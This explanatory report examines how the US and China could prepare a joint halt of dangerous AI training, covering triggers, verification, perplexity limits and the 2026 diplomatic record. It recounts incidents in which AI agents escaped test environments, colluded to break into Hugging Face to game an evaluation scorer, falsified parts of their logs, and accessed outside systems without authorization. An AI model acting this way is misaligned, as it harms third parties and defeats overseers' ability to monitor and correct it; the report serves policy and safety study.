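# Prepared US-China arrangements for halting dangerous AI training runs

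## What a prepared halt would be, and where the idea comes from

A prepared halt is a stop to specified AI work, under a trigger, procedure and checks that the United States and China have agreed on before any danger appears. Companies in these two countries train nearly all of the most capable AI systems. If evidence of danger turned up, both sides would stop the kinds of work they had listed, each would check that the other had stopped, and work would resume on terms settled beforehand. No such arrangement exists. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a line for reporting serious AI incidents to each other, but no published text commits either of them to stop anything.

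### Training runs and the companies that conduct them

A halt would mainly stop training runs, the computations that produce an AI model or train an existing one further. A model is a large network of simple processing units, and what it can do depends on the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. Training software repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce those mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. A second stage, post-training, refines the result, for instance by rewarding the model for correct mathematics or working code. Developers save copies of the weights during a run, so they can stop it without losing the work already done.

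Since January 2025, according to the same report, developers have drawn a growing share of their improvements from post-training and from giving finished models more computation when they are used. A halt that covered only giant pre-training runs would miss a good part of what advances frontier models. For that reason, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats training, post-training and inference (running a finished model) as separate activities for governments to restrict. Restrictions on inference would also cover dangerous models that already exist, which a ban on training does little to address.

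Few organizations can afford the largest runs. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the safety report's estimate, and it takes scarce staff as well as chips. The research group Epoch AI tracks where the work happens, and in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* the United States and China stand far ahead of everyone else. The writer Dror Poleg, charting Epoch's database of notable models in August 2026, found that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute that went into training frontier models. (Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations or FLOP, or the chips that supply it. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability so far.)

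AI chips are more spread out than the big training runs. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. So a halt on those companies' frontier work would leave most of the world's AI chips running, and somebody else could, in principle, use them to continue that work.

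### Loss of control and recursive self-improvement

Proposals for a halt are mainly concerned with loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. The safety report's definition covers systems operating "outside of anyone's control," where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on this distinction. A government can still order machines off when regaining control is very costly, but once it is impossible, the order comes too late. A prepared halt therefore has to start on warning signs, while people can still dispute whether the danger is real.

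An event in July 2026 shows what such a sign might look like. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), so this was not loss of control in the report's sense. But the safety report had stated in February that current systems posed no immediate risk of that kind, and the July incident casts some doubt on that assessment.

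The second idea behind the proposals is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) described the full version as a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. The company said in June that it had not reached that point, but reported that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it merged. In one experiment, it gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with about 23% for two human researchers who had worked on it for a week. Humans still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

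If self-improvement lets each AI model help build the next one faster, the time between a first clear warning and a system nobody can manage may be shorter than the time two governments need to negotiate a halt. Anthropic compares the problem with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, whose kind of inspection regime took decades to build, in both equipment and trust. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke to Nolan, said that self-improvement also goes "hand in hand" with misalignment, meaning goals or behavior that diverge from what the developers intended. A small fault in one model could pass to the model it helps build, and grow over successive rounds.

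### What a prepared halt is not

A prepared halt would need a hotline and an agreement about what each side does after a message arrives. With a hotline alone, an official who receives an alarming message remains free to do nothing, or to order the country's own companies to speed up. People easily confuse a prepared halt with a hotline, and the incident channel of September 2026 makes that confusion more likely.

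A standing treaty would restrict training from the day it takes effect, whether or not anyone has found anything wrong. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a restriction of this kind, despite its subtitle, *Building the Pause Button*. It would block every training run above a set amount of compute. Under a prepared halt, large runs go on as usual until the halt is triggered. That makes a prepared halt easier to sign, particularly for a government that doubts the danger. Unlike a fixed cap, though, it depends on somebody noticing the danger in time.

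Companies have already paused work on their own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July breach forced the company to pause its model training. In August OpenAI announced a pause of some work after finding misalignment in unreleased models. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic responded that its safeguards prevented the behavior that might call for such a pause. Neither company stopped altogether, and OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and how much work to stop. Anthropic had argued in June that one lab's pause "accomplishes much less" than a joint one because it mainly changes which lab is ahead. That argument suits a company that would rather not pause alone, but the August episode is broadly consistent with it.

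### The six steps

A working halt would go through six steps. Suppose that an American company makes the discovery (a Chinese one could just as well):

1. Evidence. Testers find that a model still in training has switched off the software that monitors it. The finding matches a trigger in the agreement.
2. Alert. Washington tells Beijing what the testers found, in enough detail to be believable and not enough to help anyone copy the model.
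3. Order to stop. Each government tells the companies under its authority to stop the listed work.
4. Checking, or verification. Each side looks for signs that the other has complied, in power use, company records, inspectors' visits or reports from the chips themselves.
5. Holding period. The runs stay stopped while researchers work out what went wrong and whether other models share the fault.
6. Restart. Work resumes once the agreed conditions hold, or once the agreed time runs out.

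On Anthropic's shorter list, a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates. Adjudication is not a separate step because nearly every step requires it. Somebody has to decide whether the evidence meets the trigger, whether a suspicious data center is a violation, and whether the fault is fixed. AI differs most from older arms control in how difficult it is to check compliance. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continues while the others wait could take the lead.

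### From company schemes to a call for government action

Most of this sequence first appeared as a plan for companies. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed five steps. First, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Second, a developer whose model fails pauses certain research and development. Third, other developers learn of the result and pause related work. Fourth, the developers analyze the capability and put precautions in place. Fifth, they resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

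Alaga and Schuett described four versions, ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure, through a contract among developers and a shared auditor, to a legal duty to test and pause. They saw antitrust law as a serious obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Governments could remove that obstacle within their own countries, but the scheme did not settle what happens when the rivals are under different governments.

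Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) addresses what should trigger a halt. It describes commitments under which, if a model has capability X, development or deployment must wait until safeguards Y are in place. In its worked example, the "tripwire" is the ability to coach a malicious person, step by step, to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer with such a model must make sure that determined users cannot get this advice from it and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal its weights. A developer who cannot do both should not deploy or even store the model, which in practice means pausing development as its models approach the tripwire.

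Nobody can run the ideal test, because it would involve novices releasing real weapons. Developers instead run easier tests and leave a safety margin by acting when a model seems close to the tripwire.

This form is attractive because people can accept it while disagreeing about when the capability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year gets safeguards soon, and someone who thinks it will never arrive gives up little beyond the cost of testing. The same reasoning applies to states, and a later proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, uses it for them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published company policies of roughly this form by 2024.

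The July breach exposed a weakness in those policies. The company that sets the condition for a pause also judges whether its own model has met it, so it can leave the question open indefinitely. OpenAI had promised to pause development if a model reached the "critical" risk level. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed that threshold, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

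Scientists meeting in Venice in September 2024 appealed to governments to take up the idea. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series between Chinese and Western scientists. Participants included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the governance scholars Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, according to the organizers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for emergency preparedness agreements. National AI safety authorities would commit to registering models, reporting incidents, setting tripwires and drawing up contingency plans, and an international body would ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures. States could enforce the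 rules by making access to their markets depend on compliance.

The Venice text has most of the parts of a prepared halt, including tripwires and plans, but no rule that crossing a tripwire in one country stops training in another. It was a statement by scientists and bound no government. Still, prominent Chinese and Western experts had agreed on those parts, and they had asked for research into how states could verify each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs.

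In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish the capacity to halt AI development from the decision to do so. They call the capacity an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery for halting on demand. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of the present course of AI development. They want an eventual worldwide halt, possibly lasting decades, but argue that people who reject that goal should still want an Off Switch because its monitoring would also help against terrorism and other security threats. An Off Switch is broader than a prepared halt, which needs only two governments and a list of work to stop.

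### Pacing the Frontier

In June 2026 the companies began asking for something similar. Anthropic said it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. About a week later OpenAI called for an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

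Its one request is that Washington back an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development, with or without a full stop. The signatories reason that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

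A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. It includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By August 2 the total had reached 1,324, as Willison noted in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* (2026) also names Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to start Safe Superintelligence.

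The signatories are senior people but a small part of the workforce. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) quotes an estimate that they make up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Meta's chief scientist signed it, but on the same day Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*.

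The signatories did not ask anyone to pause now. Mowshowitz thinks this is why so many could sign, since the request commits nobody to a view on when slowing down would be right or how bad the danger is. Nate Soares of MIRI objected to that vagueness, saying the wording lets readers picture today's security breaches when many signatories mean the end of humanity. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Next Web, complained more bluntly that the people signing run these companies and "could just stop."

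The request also leaves almost every part of a prepared halt undefined. It contains no trigger and no order to stop, and it does not mention China. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was more specific when he signed it. He did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but he thought it negligent to have no plan for one, and wrote that the United States and China "seem like all you'd need to begin with."

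## What evidence would set off a halt

A prepared halt needs a trigger, and *Pacing the Frontier* does not contain one. Washington and Beijing would have to word the trigger so that officials on both sides, given the same facts, would agree on whether they had to stop. Proposals mostly rely on one of four kinds of evidence: the compute used in a training run, a model's results on tests of dangerous capabilities, observed misbehavior, or the joint judgment of experts.

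### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is the easiest trigger to write down. The governments pick a number of floating-point operations, and any training run that will exceed it sets off the halt. The developer can calculate a run's total in advance from the number of chips and its planned length (outsiders have to estimate it), so the warning can come weeks or months before the model exists.

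*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the compute thresholds in existing laws and treaty proposals. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Most proposals for international agreements would apply rules at lower thresholds. One starts at 10²¹ FLOP and others at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range.

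The range is that wide because compute is only a proxy for danger. Models that take more compute to train tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, but neither relationship is exact. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If they doubled efficiency every year (an illustrative rate), then in three years a run just under a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model that takes about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work the review cites, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. Another proposal would have the signatories meet at least once a year. Two rival governments would struggle to renegotiate a threshold every couple of months, but a year may be too long to wait.

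A worse problem with using a compute threshold to trigger a halt is that a threshold low enough to catch a dangerous model would also catch that year's ordinary frontier models, so it would act as a permanent cap. Scholefield and colleagues treat compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for choosing which models to examine more closely, and they seem useful for little more than that.

### Capability tests

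A capability test measures what a model can do, such as break into a computer system or deceive a user. The developer, a private evaluator, or a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute can run the test. Testers can work on a saved copy of the model while training continues, so they can find a dangerous capability before the model is finished.

The if-then commitments that Karnofsky described depend on such tests, and nobody yet knows how to make them reliable. Rewording a prompt can change a score considerably, according to Scholefield and colleagues, and testers cannot foresee every route to harm. The British institute has warned that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Some models can also recognize a test and may behave better during it, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

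An alarming test result can also be misleading. The researcher Luca Righetti has pointed out that although a model that does poorly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti would first identify what evidence would convince a skeptical policymaker, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts get dangerously far with a model's help, and then design practical tests based on it. Such tests would make a better trigger for a halt, though trials with human volunteers are slow.

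Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to give positive evidence that a model is safe. They concede that developers cannot fully do this at present, because nobody can explain how a large model reaches its conclusions. Work would continue through every period of doubt if governments had to prove danger, but requiring developers to prove safety would stop it during those periods, which with today's evidence would be most of the time. A government that doubts the danger is unlikely to impose that requirement on its own companies.

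### Misbehavior and expert judgment

Observed misbehavior is something a model has done, such as disabling a monitor or leaving a closed test environment, rather than something a test shows it could do. The developer usually notices it first, through software that watches the model's actions or staff who read the logs, but sometimes the victim notices first. An automatic monitor can raise an alarm almost at once, but only if the developer has switched it on, and only for behavior somebody thought to look for. This trigger also comes late, because the model already has the ability and has used it.

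The remaining option is to let experts from both countries review all the evidence and decide whether to halt a training run. They could weigh evidence that nobody anticipated when drafting the agreement, but they would need time and access to the evidence, and they might split along national lines.

The most developed scheme of this sort is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in the same paper. They think it would need to include the United States and China to work. Under it, the decisions would be made by AI safety institutes, the public bodies that Britain, the United States, Japan and others have set up to test advanced models.

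The institutes would set a compute threshold, decide how to count the compute, and revise the threshold over time. Every model above it, ideally including military ones, would go through audits during development, at intervals the institutes approve. Public testers would see some or all of the model's inner workings as well as its answers. The institutes could also ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example is the American nuclear regulators' goal of less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core.

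If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the signatory states must make sure that its development pauses. The states, rather than the institutes, are ultimately responsible for enforcing the pause.

The proposal is short and leaves two gaps. First, it sets two standards of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model is not an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause begins only when they determine that it is one. If they are unsure, the model fails the first standard without triggering a pause, and this may be the usual case. Second, the pause applies only to the model that failed. If an American model fails, the text does not oblige a Chinese company to stop training a similar one, though such an obligation is the main thing a prepared halt would add.

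It is also unclear who would settle a disagreement between the institutes. Testers who need deep access and security clearances may be able to examine only their own country's models, so China's institute would have to accept the American institute's results on American models, and vice versa. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organizations that together did similar work.

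### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure, perplexity, that tracks a model's ability more directly than compute does. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To measure perplexity, researchers run the model on text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity. Better predictions give a lower perplexity. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

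Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. In an analysis for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A trigger for a halt could therefore use the rate at which log-perplexity falls instead of its level. One would expect a sudden acceleration if AI systems had begun to speed up AI research, though better algorithms from human researchers could also cause one.

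Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Stanciuc (2026) reported the proposal on November 23 in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Publishing its scores shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but Pachocki wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

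On November 30 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a company proposal to limit how far AI may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

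Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and released Anthropic's own curve, but raised three objections to using the measure as a limit.

The main problem with using perplexity as a trigger is that it covers only pre-training and misses what a model gains afterward from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives Kaplan's examples, which are older OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, from which perplexity is calculated, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

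Kaplan also argued that developers could easily cheat by adjusting training to worsen the number without making the model worse. A limit on pre-training alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks on which models earn rewards), and Kaplan cited evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

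Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had made similar points two days earlier in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. In their example of cheating, a developer builds an excellent model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a change in how the model splits up text was cheating or ordinary engineering. Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers under a limit would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and that whoever then broke the limit or stole the methods could leap ahead.

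They still favor the proposal as a first standard that developers could improve later, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates. Kaplan does not reject the measure either, but would add measures of capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention to AI's current share of the work of building models.

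A foreign government would also know a model's perplexity only from what the company reported. Large training runs need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, but perplexity leaves no such trace. OpenAI measured its scores on code from its private codebase, which a Chinese developer cannot use for comparison. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. They may be right, but someone acceptable to both sides would have to keep it secret from the companies whose models it tests.

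### The incidents of 2026

These triggers can be tested against the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic began disclosing in July 2026. The largest, an attack on Hugging Face, started during a capability test in which OpenAI ran its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

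METR's investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. Most people had at first taken the attack for an attempt to steal the answers, but in the investigators' view the agents could already produce answers without solving the exercises.

According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI, still unaware of its own part, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitor at OpenAI raised an alert on July 19, the company found evidence against its own agents on July 20, and it admitted responsibility on July 21. On July 24, OpenAI still had no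 date for a full account, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's technical report and METR's both appeared on August 26, more than six weeks after the attack.

| Trigger | When it could have fired | What would have gone wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute threshold | When OpenAI trained the models | Nothing that happened in July would have affected it, and it would have fired for comparable models that attacked nobody |
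| Capability test | During the ExploitGym runs | The agents had found a way to produce answers without solving the exercises, so a high score could have been false |
| Observed misbehavior | July 19 or 20, from OpenAI's monitoring | The attack was over |
| Expert judgment | Early August for a first assessment, August 26 for the published one | Investigators had to wait for OpenAI's invitation and data |

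Of the four triggers, only misbehavior would have fired because of the attack and within about a week of it. It might have fired sooner, since OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a quicker response and reported that unintended communication among agents "rose sharply over the course of training." But OpenAI trains its agents to communicate, so an alarm on unusual messages would probably have gone off all the time. OpenAI also found that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but it was not using them in its internal tests. An agreement could more practically require such monitoring for internal work, where a dangerous model would appear first.

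OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The earliest of the three incidents dated from April (Willison, 2026). In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a batch that its search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

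On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged the incident. Because a government body discovered the problem itself, it did not depend on a company to disclose it.

The wording of the trigger would have mattered more than who was watching. A trigger defined as "loss of control," in the safety report's sense of a system outside anyone's control, would have covered none of these events. One defined as "unauthorized actions on outside systems" would have covered at least six events between January and early August. That count leaves out an episode, mentioned in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), in which a model escaped its test environment and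 posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Few governments would sign an agreement that stopped frontier training nearly every month. A usable trigger lies somewhere between these two wordings, perhaps at coordinated attacks by many agents or at attempts to falsify records, and negotiators would have to define it in advance.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Serious incidents are so rare among the things AI models do that even accurate monitors produce mostly false alarms. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for its July disclosure and found unauthorized access in six, or about 1 in 23,500.

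Suppose a monitor detects all six real incidents and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless runs. It would raise 6 real alarms and 141 false ones, so each alarm would have about a 4% chance of being real.

The operator can set the monitor to require stronger evidence before it raises an alarm. Suppose it then wrongly flags only one harmless run in 100,000 but catches only three of the six real cases. It would raise between four and five alarms on average, about two thirds of them real.

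Human reviewers can improve on both settings. If experts examine all 147 alarms from the looser monitor, recognize every real case and wrongly uphold one false alarm in fifty, they will uphold all six real incidents and about three false alarms. About two thirds of the upheld alarms are again real, but this time no incident is missed. Review can be slow, however. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spread over two and a half weeks, on a single incident. It might make sense to let a machine alarm stop one run for a few days, but require a reviewed finding for a halt in both countries.

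These figures probably overstate how well the monitor would perform. Anthropic's search missed at least one incident, and the signs that would justify an international halt should be much rarer than a break-in during a test, so an even smaller share of alarms would be real.

The right threshold for a halt depends on how bad a missed warning would be compared with a needless halt, so better data would not settle it. People who think a missed warning could end in human extinction will accept many needless halts, while those who find that far-fetched will see each one as a waste of billions of dollars and a lost lead. The two governments could therefore agree on every probability above and still want different thresholds. Each needless halt would also make the next warning harder to believe.

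### Evidence that only one company holds

METR had better access to the July incident than any foreign government could expect. OpenAI invited METR's investigators and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Even so, OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published report, withheld some quantities, and limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where its report notes otherwise. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

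METR found that the agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An official in Beijing reading the report would have to trust OpenAI's choice of data, an American organization's analysis, and logs that the agents had partly falsified. An American official would be in the same position if the report came from a Chinese laboratory.

That official would also have to consider whether the alarm was a tactic, since a country whose companies had fallen behind could gain from stopping everyone. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes the suspicion that already surrounds technical findings. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned Claude internally, while American officials were considering extra security reviews of Chinese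 models. Xiao, who is deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also points to an "expertise-authority gap," in which the people who understand the evidence mostly work in companies and universities, while those who could order a halt work in government.

Wider access would help. METR has asked for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data and, for the most thorough inquiries, to see how a model behaves when parts of that data are left out. A company is unlikely to give a rival state such access. Evidence that the other side can reproduce may be more promising. If the fault comes from a training method that both countries use, Chinese researchers could look for it in Chinese models without having to trust anyone else's account.

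If a halt depends on what companies disclose, they also have a reason to look less hard for problems. METR's investigators wrote that they were aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgment calls. OpenAI risked embarrassment and lawsuits when it came forward. Under a prepared halt, a company that came forward could also halt its own training and its competitors'.

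### Shared definitions

American and Chinese experts have been working on a common vocabulary. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had held 14 rounds and issued three reports on AI terminology by June 2026. Unofficial talks like these, known as Track 2, let scholars and former officials try out language that governments are not ready to adopt, and the resulting glossaries do not bind either state.

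American and Chinese experts seem to worry about similar risks. Loss of control, AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons have come up in the unofficial talks. In a September article, Xiao suggests that the official dialogue borrow its categories from the *International AI Safety Report*: misuse, malfunction and systemic risks. A trigger for loss of control would come under malfunction.

They have made much less progress on how serious a malfunction must be before anyone has to act. Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua contributors, still lists common frameworks for grading and assessing risks as a goal for the two countries. Xiao sees "room for convergence" on subjects including testing methods, risk classification and incident reporting, so the two countries presumably have not agreed on these yet.

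American coverage and Xiao interpreted the July incident very differently. American coverage was mostly about OpenAI's failure to notice what its agents were doing. Xiao emphasized that an open Chinese model from the company Z.ai helped contain them, and took the episode as an argument for cooperation. Xiao also warned that a government with little time and little trust could mistake an AI accident for a deliberate attack. If the 700 agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, then for at least three days even OpenAI could not have told officials in Beijing that it was an accident.

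## How an alert would pass between Washington and Beijing

If American testers found a dangerous model in training, US officials would have to warn Chinese officials quickly and convincingly. The September 2026 incident channel could carry such warnings. It followed nearly three years of occasional talks, and each government has published a single sentence setting it up.

### The official record, 2023 to 2026

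The talks go back to November 2023, when President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Biden promised to convene experts to discuss AI risk and safety, according to *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024).

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, but produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on chips. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) rates the results as modest.

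The two delegations were poorly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the Americans as generalists too. It blames the channel's collapse after the 2025 change of administration mainly on the shortage of technical staff with real authority.

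After Biden and Xi's last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement concerns which decisions each military may leave to machines, and it does not require either government to tell the other anything.

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House made no matching announcement at the time, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Discussions took about four months to begin. Bessent had expected them within four to eight weeks, according to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel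 on AI Incidents*.

The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security at talks on the weekend of September 19 and 20, days before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The talks were part of a round of trade consultations, so AI shared the agenda with tariffs (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Before the talks, Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Bessent would lead for the United States and that Vice Premier He Lifeng might lead for China. One of Chen's sources described an American idea that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks.

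### Two versions of the September agreement

Each government published its own account of what Trump and Xi had agreed. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on September 25. China's account came out on September 26, from the State Council and in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

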